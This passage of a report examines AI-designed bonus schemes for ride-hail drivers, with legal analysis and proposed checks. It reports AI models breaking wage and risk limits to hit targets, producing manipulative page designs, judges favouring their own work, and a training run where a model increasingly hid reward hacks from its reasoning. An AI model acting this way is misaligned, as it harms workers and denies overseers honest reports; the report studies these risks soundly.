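Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem with three further prompts, using two of the models and six kinds of website part:

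| Prompt | Parts with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| No interests mentioned | 54.2% |
| Usability principles | 56.9% |
| An instruction to avoid deceptive designs | 48.6% |
| A definition of deceptive designs | 45.8% |
| Human values such as welfare, autonomy and informed consent | 38.9% |

The paper recommends the prompt about human values, which had the lowest rate of deceptive designs. But the differences in the table are not statistically significant, and almost all of the improvement came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3 produced about the same number of deceptive designs with every prompt. Usability principles may have failed because they overlap with sales techniques. For example, a model told to make functions highly visible can comply by making the "buy" button very large.

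The models also had to explain their designs, which exposed problems that weren't visible on the pages. For example, only the explanation shows that a harmless-looking sign-up form will pop up when a customer has filled her cart and won't let her continue without joining. Similarly, the screen in design D would look like the one in B, but an explanation could reveal where the target came from.

No customers used the pages in either study. We can't infer how many people deceptive designs would affect from the number on a page, and the same limit applies to Akbulut and colleagues' counts of tactics.

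### Models that set wages

Few experiments let models make decisions about pay. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, gave eight models simulated economic tasks, including setting wages and running an online platform. Each of the 828 test cases had a goal, such as lower labor costs, and a limit that the model should respect, such as the minimum wage. In some cases the user asked the model to break the limit, in others a character such as a manager pushed for it, and in the rest the only pressure came from the goal.

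With only a goal, the models still broke the limit in 10.1 to 29.5 percent of the decisions they carried out, depending on the model. In cases with a cap on risky investments, all eight models obeyed the cap when the user asked them to exceed it, but two exceeded it more than 90 percent of the time when they had only a target for returns. These cases were exceptional, since six of the eight models had higher violation rates overall when the user asked for a violation, but they show that a model can refuse an improper request but do the same thing when pursuing an ordinary target.

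Ling and colleagues also ran simulations over 30 periods in which the performance target kept rising. Some models that had initially obeyed the limits began to break them. A company that raises its goal for evening trips every month may put similar pressure on the model that designs its incentives.

These tests depend on rules that a computer or another model can check, such as bans on paying less than the minimum wage or hiding a fee. Offering a driver $60 for 20 trips because she usually stops at 18 breaks no such rule, so a model could pass every wage test and still choose design D.

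*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) studies incentives that are closer to bonuses. In its games, a language model acts as a manager with ten tokens for rewards and ten for punishments. Each reward token adds three to a worker's total, and each punishment token subtracts three. In some versions, the workers elect a manager every five rounds. But the workers are also AI agents, so the games can't show how such a manager would affect people, who may be tired or need the money.

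Most other research on manipulation by language models concerns conversation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes two collections of tests for chatbots. In one of them, about half of the conversations, drawn from 14 models, contained manipulative patterns. The paper also cites evidence that people who recognize a manipulative design still report that it influences them, which supports Klenk's doubts about the hidden-influence account. Unlike a chatbot, which has to persuade people with words, a model that designs incentives can change how much someone is paid for the twentieth trip.

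There is therefore very little direct evidence about AI-designed incentives. The square game tested the timing of rewards on real people, but it paid only pennies and didn't use a language model. iFood's trial let a model choose discounts for real customers and measured orders and costs, but not whether customers were glad they had ordered. None of these experiments gave a model a budget for human workers' bonuses and then checked which human tendencies its designs relied on.

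A ride-hail company could run such an experiment. It could give a model its drivers' records, a budget and the goal of increasing evening trips, without mentioning loss aversion or personal targets, and see whether the model proposed something like A or something like D. It could then randomly assign drivers to the model's design or to a plain bonus per trip with the same budget. Besides counting trips, it would need to find out whether the drivers were better off.

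## What laws and developers' rules say

Lawmakers and AI developers have written rules about manipulation without waiting for such an experiment. The main rules do not clearly forbid design C (the $60 advance credit) or design D (the target fitted to each driver). Some apply only to serious harm, and others protect customers but not workers. The European Union's directive on platform work comes closest to forbidding them, but most member states have not yet written it into their own laws.

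### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. A company that breaks it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) bans selling or using an AI system if all of these are true:

- The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort a person's behavior materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to decide in an informed way.
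- She therefore makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
- Her decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret each condition. They don't bind the courts, and they recommend reading the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are high.

C probably counts as a manipulative technique. The Commission writes that such techniques typically exploit "cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities, or situational factors," and loss aversion is one of the best-known biases. The Commission's examples include a system that uses personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to an individual. D has much the same purpose, though it tailors a number instead of a message.

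But the ban covers only AI systems. If a manager designs C and ordinary payroll software credits the $60, Article 5 does not apply. If a language model proposes C and the manager adopts it for every driver, it is unclear whether the model has used the technique or only suggested it. D doesn't raise this problem, because the model sets each target itself.

The European Commission also takes a position on two questions that divide philosophers. It says that a technique can be manipulative even if the person is aware of it, provided they can't control or resist its effect. A company therefore can't defend C just by pointing out that drivers can see the credit. The Commission also says that a system can break the ban without any human intending it to manipulate people, for example because it learned manipulative tactics from its training data. (It cites Carroll and colleagues' paper on manipulation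 by AI systems here.) This could cover the bandit algorithm that settled on the message about $200. The ban exempts "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions, but the algorithm keeps showing the message because it works.

In the Commission's view, an informed decision requires a person to understand her options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect her behavior. Under D, the driver doesn't know that a model chose her target, so her decision doesn't meet the last requirement. The company can explain C to her in full, so it is harder to show that C impairs her decision. Field experiments have also found that loss-framed pay produces very little extra work, which would help a company argue that C does not materially distort behavior.

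That argument relies on averages, but a few drivers may respond strongly. The Commission normally looks at the effect on an average member of the targeted group, as in consumer law, but it allows authorities to consider particular individuals when the influence is personalized. That exception may apply to D, because each driver gets her own target.

### Significant harm

Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. In the earlier example, C left a driver $20 worse off once her tiredness was counted against the $60. If this happened to 10,000 drivers every week, together they would be about $10 million a year worse off. But the European Commission says the effect on each individual must be significant, so a large total is not enough.

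Each driver would be about $1,000 a year worse off, but that figure depends on the dollar value she puts on being tired. Her bank statements would show only a gain of $60 a week, so a regulator looking for financial harm could conclude that C had helped her.

Physical harm would make a stronger case. The ban covers both actual and reasonably likely harm, including harm to other people, such as passengers. The Commission also considers whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. A company that runs D knows how long each driver has been working and when she usually stops. If it raises targets for drivers who have already driven for ten hours, it can hardly claim that tired driving was unforeseeable. It could reduce the risk by withholding offers after a set number of hours. Article 5 may therefore do more to limit when companies use D than to stop them from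 using it at all.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The listed vulnerabilities do not include a dislike of losses or unfinished goals. They may include debt, because the Commission accepts that over-indebtedness, temporary unemployment and migration status can count. Suppose D learns to set the harshest targets for drivers behind on their rent. According to the Commission, a system that accidentally disadvantages poor people does not automatically exploit them. But the company would be in a much weaker position if it knew about the pattern and the likely harm and did nothing.

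Lawmakers have since added bans to Article 5 concerning sexual images of people who have not consented and child sexual abuse material, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The new bans took effect on December 2, 2026, and do not affect incentives.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, applies to companies that organize work through apps. It covers automated decisions about earnings, and most of its rules on such decisions apply without proof of harm.

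Its disclosure rules would change D considerably. A platform must tell workers which main parameters its automated systems use, how important each one is, and how a worker's own behavior affects the decisions. It must tell them this before it makes changes that affect working conditions, and again whenever a worker asks. Workers can also demand an explanation of a particular decision and discuss it with a contact person. A driver with a target of 20 trips could therefore ask why her colleague's target is 30, and the honest answer would be that the platform set hers at 20 because she usually stops at 18.

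This would largely remove the secrecy of D, but only if she thinks to ask. A company might give everyone a general notice that past activity affects offers, which most drivers would probably ignore. It might also argue that a bonus target falls outside the directive's definition of automated decision-making because it does not "significantly affect" her. That argument seems weak, because the definition specifically mentions earnings.

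The directive also forbids platforms from processing data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, or from inferring that state from other data. It is unclear whether this rules out estimating a driver's λ, which is supposed to be a lasting tendency rather than a passing state. D can work without λ, because trip counts are enough to show where the driver stops. The rule would apply more clearly to a system that inferred that a driver felt discouraged on a given night and sent her a bonus offer.

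A similar ban on inferring a worker's state of health might prevent a platform from using a driver's data to infer that she is exhausted and should go home. The European Commission, by contrast, lists detecting tired drivers and telling them to rest as a beneficial use of AI. A platform could avoid the need to infer exhaustion by limiting every driver's hours.

None of this does much about C, which hides nothing and needs no personal data. The relevant rule, as summarized by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety and health at work, bars platforms from using automated systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on platform workers or endangers their safety or health. The prospect of losing $60 puts pressure on workers, but so does any deadline, and courts will have to decide how much is undue. They could compare C with B, because any additional pressure under C comes from the presentation,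 and it is hard to see what legitimate purpose that pressure serves.

A self-employed driver may be unable to use the rule on undue pressure because it refers to platform workers. The European Parliament and Council define a platform worker as someone who has an employment relationship, or whom the law treats as having one. Self-employed drivers do get the rights to information and data protection. The directive also makes employment easier to establish by presuming that a worker is an employee where the facts indicate direction and control, unless the company proves otherwise. Still, two drivers could receive the same advance credit and feel equally anxious about losing it, but only one might have a legal complaint.

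Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and give them the training and authority to overrule decisions. Giving the manager an hour to approve 41 designs would not meet this standard. The directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years. A company that revises its bonuses weekly could use about 100 versions between evaluations.

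### After the December deadline

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and only four met the deadline (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, 2026). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by the day before the deadline, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists with the other three.

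Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, had recently asked the government for one, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026). A directive mainly binds governments, so until Germany passes a law, a driver in Berlin generally can't sue a private company for breaking the directive. She may therefore have no right under it to learn why her target is 20.

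Drivers in those countries still have some protection from older laws. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. But a case is much harder to build around a bonus target that was two trips too high than around a lost account, which is an obvious harm with a known date.

### Customers and workers

Passengers have more protection against manipulation than drivers do. EU consumer law already bans misleading and aggressive sales practices, and the European Commission points out that, unlike the AI Act, it does not require significant harm.

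On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would strengthen these rules. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on it. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a general ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, along with a list of designs that would always be unfair. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for some breaches. The rules would apply a year after the law enters into force.

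Under the proposal, a regulator could ask whether a ride-hail company manipulated passengers with a screen that gave them a $60 credit and took it back unless they made 20 trips. The proposal does not cover the same screen when the company shows it to drivers, because they are using the app to work and are not its customers. Lawmakers may have assumed that labor law would protect workers, but it has traditionally dealt with matters such as wages, hours and dismissal, and much less with screen design.

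Even for customers, the proposal restricts harmful personalized pricing only where the seller knows with reasonable certainty that a customer is a minor or vulnerable. A company could still look for the smallest discount that would get each customer to order, as iFood's model does in Brazil. The Commission's impact assessment had favored a broader ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves that ban out. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question its scope and want closer study of whether it protects consumers from personalized prices.

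### Earnings claims in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and in ride-hailing it has mainly acted against misleading claims about pay. Uber agreed in 2017 to pay $20 million to settle charges that it had exaggerated what drivers could earn.

Lyft agreed to pay $2.1 million in 2024 over similar charges, some of which concerned a kind of threshold bonus. Lyft had advertised guaranteed earnings for drivers who completed a set number of rides. If the guarantee was $900 and a driver earned $850 from those rides, Lyft paid her another $50, not another $900. The agency alleged that Lyft had failed to make this clear.

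The case suggests how the agency might approach C. If the app adds $60 to a driver's balance without clearly explaining that she can lose it, the company may be deceiving her. If the explanation is clear, the company has told her the truth, and her dislike of losing the money is probably not the agency's concern. A case against D would have to rest on what the company left out. The agency could argue that drivers would want to know that their targets are personal, but that claim is less straightforward than one about a false earnings figure.

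In 2025 Colorado legislators considered House Bill 25-1264, which would have restricted the use of surveillance data to set individual wages and prices. The bill did not pass that year. Such a law would suit D well, because it covers how a company decides what to offer each worker, but it would not affect C if every driver got the same $60.

### What developers tell their models

Developers can influence a design before any driver sees it by training a model to refuse or raise objections. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes the values and behavior that the AI company Anthropic wants its general-purpose Claude models to have. It treats manipulation as illegitimate influence that bypasses a person's rational agency. This is close to the philosophers' idea of bypassing reason and has the same difficulty with guilt trips.

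The constitution's honesty norms cover only what Claude itself asserts. They would apply if Claude were chatting with a driver and used the round number to keep her on the road, but not if a manager asked Claude to write the same message for the company to send. Helping other people to manipulate falls under the constitution's guidance on avoiding harm, which requires Claude to weigh harms and benefits. Claude should almost never manipulate the driver itself, but it may help the manager do so if the benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

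There are good reasons for this distinction. Novelists, teachers and fraud investigators all need help with manipulative material, and a model that applied its own standard of honesty to everything it wrote could not draft a villain's speech. But a bonus scheme can influence thousands of real drivers, who will not know that Claude had any part in it.

The constitution also gives the drivers a weaker position than the manager. Askell and colleagues distinguish principals, whose instructions Claude should follow within limits, from other people, whose interests it should merely take into account. The company is a principal, but drivers who never use Claude are not. Claude should also respect a company's right to make reasonable product decisions without explaining them. A manager's request for targets just above each driver's usual stopping point could well seem to be such a decision.

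Ethics comes before helpfulness in the constitution's priorities, so Claude could refuse or propose a different scheme. To decide, it would have to estimate the harm, probably from trip records that don't show how tired the drivers were. It might reasonably conclude that two extra trips are a small matter. The guidance on harm has one advantage over a rule against manipulation, which is that Claude can object to a dangerous offer, such as an openly stated bonus for driving in a storm, without deciding whether it is manipulative.

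The constitution describes how Claude is meant to behave. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behavior may not always match it, so the constitution doesn't show how often Claude would agree to design D.

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, the company's counterpart to the constitution, OpenAI makes a broader commitment not to let people use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. This protects people who never talk to the model, and D is both targeted and large-scale. But the commitment helps drivers only if D counts as manipulation, which is disputed. The Model Spec's more detailed rules against steering people toward a hidden agenda concern the model's own conduct toward its users, so they leave much the same gap as Anthropic's honesty norms.

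In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind uses in addition to its ordinary safety measures. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Before releasing such a model, the company reviews whether it has reduced the risk enough. DeepMind's experiment with 10,101 participants measured abilities of this kind.

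C and D fall well below that level. A company can set a target two trips above a driver's usual total without exceptional persuasive ability, and the harm to each driver is probably modest. In April 2026 DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels in some areas to catch less extreme risks earlier. But Flynn and colleagues define the threshold for manipulation in terms of people's interactions with the model, and drivers under D never interact with the model that sets their targets.

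## Checks a model could run on its own incentive designs

Without waiting for a regulator to examine its bonuses, a company could have the model that designs them check each design before any driver sees it. The model already has the alternatives, the drivers' records and predictions of how drivers will respond, so it can do much of the checking with little extra work. But somebody else has to check its answers, because the model also recommended the design.

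What a check catches depends on the definition of manipulation it uses. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, because each reveals some cases and misses others. A check for secrecy would catch the fitted target in design D but pass the advance credit in design C, because drivers can see it. For the sake of safety, Kenton and colleagues tried to cover every case with a single broad definition, but they conceded that it might be "too wide-ranging," and Klenk thinks it could burden designers with too many requirements. Several narrow checks seem better, since a bad result then points to a particular part of the design.

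Some of these checks come from published work. Carroll and colleagues describe how to use causal influence diagrams, and in *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation*, Klenk (2023) suggests looking at which of the available options an organization chose. The other checks are proposals that apply the philosophical accounts and economic models to bonuses, and a company should test them before relying on them.

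| Check | Basis |
|---|---|
| Tell drivers how and why the incentive works | Proposal based on the hidden-influence account |
| Compare the chosen option with the rejected ones | Klenk's suggestion |
| Predict the response without loss aversion or a progress bar | Proposal based on economists' models of reference points |
| Compare the design with a proportional bonus of equal cost | Proposal based on the contrast between designs A and B |
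| Change a driver's record and see whether her target moves | Proposal aimed at design D |
| Draw a causal influence diagram | Published method |
| Ask drivers later whether they are glad | Proposal based on Kim and Werbach's rule of thumb |

### Telling the driver

In the disclosure test, the model checks whether the incentive would still work if the driver knew how and why it works, and whether she would accept it.

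The model that designed the incentive first has to write the disclosure. Klenk points out that "hidden" influence could mean that the person doesn't know what outcome the influencer wants, what psychological mechanism the influence relies on, or how it came about. An honest disclosure should cover all three. For the message about $200, it might read: "We want you to take another trip. Drivers often keep going when they see that they are close to a round number. Our software chose this message because it worked on other drivers. Reaching $200 does not change your pay." For D, the company would have to add that a model set the target at 20 because the driver usually stops at 18.

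The model can predict how many drivers would keep driving after reading this, and the company can test the prediction by showing the text to a random group. If the effect disappears, the message depended on something drivers didn't know. If the effect remains, the message may still be harmful, just as C can still work on a driver who understands it. Klenk cites research in which telling people that an advertisement was personalized did not significantly change their decisions. Whether drivers accept the incentive therefore matters more, and a model can only guess at this until the company asks them. The company may worry that disclosure will make drivers leave, but Lyft's drivers worked longer after it began showing them how it divided their fares.

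Disclosure can also be manipulative. Klenk discusses the FICO credit score, which more than 90 percent of American lenders use. People can find out what counts toward the score, such as paying bills on time. Wang argued that this openness manipulates people because they come to see the rules as natural and stop questioning them. Klenk doubts that openness exploits anyone here, since an unfair scoring system would be just as unfair if nobody explained it. But he agrees that transparency can be manipulative when a company chooses an explanation for its effect on people's behavior rather than to help them understand. For example, an organization that explains its algorithm in a video is manipulating people if it chose video to win their favor, but not if it did so because people learn more from videos.

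Imagine that a company tests three true explanations of D:

| Explanation | Drivers who can say why their target is 20 | Drivers who reach 20 trips |
|---|---|---|
| "We set your target at 20 because you usually stop at 18." | 80% | 40% |
| "We base targets on past trips." | 45% | 47% |
| "This is your personal goal for the week." | 10% | 52% |

On Klenk's account, the company has manipulated drivers if its software keeps the last explanation because it produces the most trips, even though the company told them the truth. Klenk tentatively suggests that regulators look at which means of influence an organization chose when some would have revealed more reasons than others. The model designing the incentives could make this possible by saving the rejected versions along with both percentages. A single choice may have an innocent reason, but if the software drops the clearer version every time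 it produces slightly fewer trips, nobody could seriously claim that its purpose is to inform drivers.

### A driver who is $12 short

The reference-point formula gives a more exact check on the log-off message. A driver has earned $188, and the next trip pays $12. As she logs off, the company reminds her that she is close to $200. Assume that the reminder makes $200 her target and without it she would have valued the next $12 at $12.

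With λ at 2, stopping at $188 feels like a loss of 2 × $12, or $24. Reaching $200 removes that loss, so the trip is worth $24 to her. She will drive if $24 is enough to make up for the time and tiredness. With λ at 1, stopping feels like a loss of $12, so the trip is worth $12, as it was before she saw the reminder.

| Cost of the trip to her | No reminder | Reminder, λ = 2 | Reminder, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
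| $8 | Drives | Drives | Drives |
| $18 | Goes home | Drives | Goes home |
| $30 | Goes home | Goes home | Goes home |

The reminder changes her decision only if the trip costs her between $12 and $24. If 1,000 drivers are in her position and their costs are spread evenly from zero to $40, 300 would take the trip without the reminder and 600 with it. When the designing model sets λ to 1 to remove loss aversion, its prediction drops back to 300. At the lower average estimate of λ, 1.31, the trip is worth $15.72 and about 393 drivers would take it. The size of the effect depends heavily on λ, whose value economists still dispute, but with either estimate the model would attribute all the extra trips to loss aversion.

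Other messages would pass this check. If the company truthfully told the driver that the next trip pays $20 when she had expected $12, the trip would be worth $20 to her even with λ at 1, so she would have an ordinary reason to take it.

The calculation shows what the reminder relies on, but not whether the company is wrong to use it. The numbers would be the same if the driver had set the $200 target herself and asked for the reminder, and they don't depend on whether loss aversion is a mistake or a preference. A company that offered $3 extra per trip during a dangerous storm would also pass the check, because the offer works through pay alone. A large drop in predicted trips is therefore only a reason to look more closely at a design.

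The check can also mislead. If the driver needs exactly $200 for tomorrow's rent, she has a good reason to care about the last $12, but a statistical model with only her trip records might misclassify this as loss aversion. Setting λ to 1 removes only loss aversion, so the check can miss other influences. Uber's log-off screen also highlighted the button for continuing to drive, and some drivers may press a highlighted button out of habit, whatever their λ.

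A language model also has no λ that anyone can reset. It can write that a driver without loss aversion would go home, but it would only be repeating what textbooks say. To run the check properly, it needs a separate statistical model of how drivers behave, and estimating λ for that model is as hard as it was for the economists who studied taxi drivers.

For a message that doesn't change anyone's pay, an experiment works better than this calculation and doesn't require estimating λ. In the bandit example, 31 percent of drivers took another trip after seeing the round number, compared with 20 percent after a plain goodbye. Pay was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the 11-point difference.

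### Separating the money from the psychology

Design B is harder to check because the money and the progress bar work together. Drivers may also come to count on the $60, in which case loss aversion adds to its effect. The designing model can predict the response with and without each of these. Here is a possible result for 100 drivers who receive the offer:

| | Drivers who reach 20 trips without a bar | Drivers who reach 20 trips with a bar |
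|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 55 | 62 |
| λ = 2 | 60 | 70 |

If 20 of these drivers would have reached 20 trips without any bonus, the money alone brings in 35 more, and loss aversion and the bar bring in another 15. How to divide those 15 is less clear because the two effects reinforce each other. The bar adds seven drivers when λ is 1 and ten when λ is 2. The model should report the range of seven to ten instead of picking whichever figure makes the bar look better.

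The company should also compare B with a proportional bonus that costs the same. B costs $4,200 if 70 drivers earn $60 each. Say that the 100 drivers would make 1,600 trips without a bonus, at $12 a trip. With an elasticity of 0.5, as in Chen and Sheldon's study of surge pricing, an extra $2.40 per trip would raise this to about 1,760 trips and also cost about $4,200. The model might then predict:

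| Bonus scheme, each costing about $4,200 | Trips |
|---|---|
| Proportional bonus | 1,760 |
| Threshold bonus, λ = 1, no bar | 1,795 |
| Threshold bonus, λ = 2, with a bar | 1,820 |

(In the middle row, fewer drivers reach the threshold, so the model raises the bonus until the company spends the same amount.)

The threshold bonus produces 60 more trips than the proportional one. Of these, 35 arise because the company no longer spends money on drivers who stop well short of 20 trips, and the other 25 come from loss aversion and the bar. In this example, the company could drop the bar and keep 35 of the 60 extra trips, knowing that it was giving up the other 25. Loss-framed pay has produced little extra work in field experiments, so companies may often lose little by giving it up.

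B pays nothing to drivers who fall short, so they can be worse off even when the cost to the company is the same. The model designing the incentive should therefore list drivers' gains and losses as well as the number of trips.

### Changing a driver's record

To check for D, the designing model can change one fact in a driver's record and recalculate her offer. For example, a driver who usually stops after 18 trips might have a target of 20. If changing the 18 to 24 raises her target to 26, the target depends on when she usually stops.

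This doesn't yet show that the company is exploiting a weakness. The Thai delivery company adjusted its thresholds so that less active riders could earn bonuses too, and its system would probably respond in the same way. A more revealing test is to change how the driver has reacted to unfinished goals. Perhaps she kept driving on two of the last ten evenings when she was close to a target. If the model changes this to nine out of ten and the bonus for the same 20 trips falls from $16 to $6, the company would be paying her less because she struggles to leave a goal unfinished, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for that.

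Even if the company removes the record of near misses, the system might reach the same offer by using drivers' exact log-off times to work out who can't resist a target. The company should therefore also compare the final offers with a record of near misses that the system can't access. It should look most closely at the drivers with the harshest offers, since an average can hide a badly treated minority, as in the chatbot experiments by Williams and colleagues.

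### What the objective rewards

Carroll and colleagues describe a way to examine the system that produces the designs, rather than one design at a time, as the checks so far do. It uses a causal influence diagram, which shows the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward the system tries to increase, with arrows from causes to effects. If a path runs from a decision through some fact to the reward, the system has an "instrumental control incentive" over that fact, meaning it can increase its reward by changing the fact.

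For two familiar cases, the paths are:

- **Design A:** offer → pay for the next trip → decision to drive → reward
- **Message about $200:** message → driver's reference point → decision to drive → reward

Both paths go through the driver's decision, as with any incentive that works, but the first reaches it through her pay and the second through what she feels as a loss.

The result depends on how the engineer draws the diagram. An engineer who grouped the driver's pay, reference point and tiredness under "driver's state" would get the same path for both cases. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear which facts and arrows belong in a diagram, and that a person's beliefs and preferences may be hard to separate.

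The period over which the system counts its reward also matters. If it is rewarded for tonight's trips, it can gain by reminding the driver of $200 tonight. If it is rewarded for a whole year's trips, it can also gain by getting her used to earning $200 every night, because she will then aim for $200 without a reminder. Carroll and colleagues warn that a longer horizon creates more opportunities for manipulation. Their example is a recommender system, which can't addict someone with one recommendation but might do so gradually.

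A system with an incentive to manipulate people won't necessarily do so, because it may have too little data or never come across the tactic. A language model could still manipulate people even if a diagram of the company's objective shows no incentive to, because it may have learned the tactic from its training text.

If the diagram shows a worrying path, the company can try to remove it, for example by barring the system from sending messages at log-off or by heavily penalizing influence on drivers. It can also hide the path from the system. Carroll and colleagues describe choosing actions with a deliberately inaccurate causal model, in which the system can't affect certain parts of a person's state. Farquhar and colleagues, whose work they discuss, use the term "delicate state" for the things a system should have no incentive to change, such as beliefs and moods.

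The calculation with λ at 1 provides a model of this kind. If the system ranks designs by the number of trips it predicts for drivers without loss aversion, the reminder about $200 adds no predicted trips and so doesn't raise a design's rank. But the company would have to stop the system from learning directly from real trips, because real drivers do respond to the reminder, and a bandit that counts their trips would soon favor it again.

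### Asking drivers later

Asking drivers whether they are glad they kept driving requires less theory than the other checks, but the company can do it only after it has used the design. It also needs a comparison group. Suppose 40 of 100 drivers keep driving after seeing the reminder, compared with 35 of 100 who see a plain goodbye. The next day, 12 of the 40 and 7 of the 35 regret it. The reminder led to five extra trips and five extra regrets, though regret rates of 30 and 20 percent may not seem alarming. If the reminder changed nothing for the drivers who would have continued anyway, all five drivers it kept on the road regretted it.

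The company would learn more by asking drivers about the trip than about the reminder. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may misunderstand how a system works, and that asking whether it changed their behavior may itself prompt them to say yes. Some drivers will regret a trip only because they got stuck in traffic, but the comparison group helps here too, since traffic should affect both groups about equally.

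Drivers' approval may also be a result of the reminders. After a year, a driver may have made $200 her own goal and be grateful for the reminders. Carroll and colleagues discuss research that compares people with how they would have changed without the system, because people's preferences change for many ordinary reasons. A ride-hail company could approximate this by never showing the reminders to some randomly chosen drivers. If, after a year, the drivers who saw the reminders care much more about reaching $200 than those who didn't, the company should give less weight to their approval.

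### Models as judges of manipulation

A company with thousands of designs will want a language model to read them and flag the manipulative ones. The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues shows how much work it takes to find out whether such a model can be trusted. To test theirs, they assembled 499 replies from 271 conversations and collected 5,401 annotations, mostly from crowd-workers, as well as judgments from experts and their own team. If the annotations were spread evenly over the eight tactics, each tactic in each reply would have an average of between one and two, which is little to go on when people disagree.

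A judge's false alarms matter most when manipulation is rare. An imaginary judge might catch 80 percent of the replies that use a manipulative tactic and wrongly flag 5 percent of the others. If it flagged 8.8 percent of replies, as the real judge did under non-explicit steering, only about 5 percent of replies would actually use a tactic, and more than half of the flags would be false. If it flagged 30.3 percent, as the real judge did under explicit steering, about one flag in nine would be false. A model that rarely designs manipulative bonuses would be in the first situation, with a large share of its judge's flags being false.

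Testing designs on simulated drivers could introduce another error. Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with simulated participants, and the model used manipulative tactics more often with them than with real people. The researchers think this was probably because the two groups behave differently in conversation.

Reviewing screens and payment rules is a different task from reviewing conversations. When Chen, Shen and colleagues told models to avoid deceptive designs on shopping pages, the instruction made little difference. Their result measures how models build pages rather than how well they review them, but a model that could easily recognize a deceptive design would presumably have left more of them out. To catch D, a judge must also see the rule that sets the target, because the screen doesn't show it.

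A model may find it especially hard to judge its own work. In the study by Krauß and colleagues, ChatGPT gave no warning about the deceptive pages it built. Nobody had asked it to review the pages, and it might have recognized the problem if asked. But a company that relies on a model to raise objections unprompted may not get any.

A company can test whether a model used to judge incentive designs favors the ones it created. It could submit the same 100 designs with no label, then labeled as another model's work, then labeled as the judge's own. If the judge flags 30 without a label but only 18 when they are labeled as its own, it is lenient toward its own work. Because the judge may recognize its own style without a label, the company should also include designs by people and other models, and have human reviewers give a verdict on every design. The human verdicts would also reveal problems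 that the judge misses under every label. For example, a judge that never flags loss framing may well have used it in its own designs for the same reason.

### Silence in a plan

Reviewers could instead read the designing model's written plan. If it contains the sentence "drivers near a target keep driving," they know what to investigate, but they learn much less from a plan that doesn't mention targets.

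Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), gives a reason for caution. It describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the model sometimes earned a good score through shortcuts, known as reward hacks, instead of doing the task properly. A penalty for these shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning.

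During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent, so a reviewer who only counted those words would have concluded that hacking was declining. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a similar run without the pressure on its reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure probably caused the rise in unmentioned hacks.

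If 200 of 1,000 incentive designs relied on a hidden shortcut, a reviewer who approved every design whose plan didn't mention one would let through about 22 of them at the first rate and 73 at the second. A company that rents a model may not know how the developer trained it, so it can't tell which rate is closer to the truth. Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability did not exist yet.

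Google's training run concerned shortcuts in tasks, not bonuses for drivers. An omission from a plan also doesn't have to mean that the model is hiding something. It may have copied the progress bar from other apps without considering why they work. The bandit that selected the message about $200 writes no plan. In either case, asking the model whether it relied on loss aversion only produces more text with the same limits. Changing a driver's record and recalculating her offer is more reliable, because it tests what the system does.

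A company should also avoid penalizing a model for mentioning loss aversion in its incentive plans. The penalty might make the plans more pleasant to read without changing the bonuses.

### Evidence from outside

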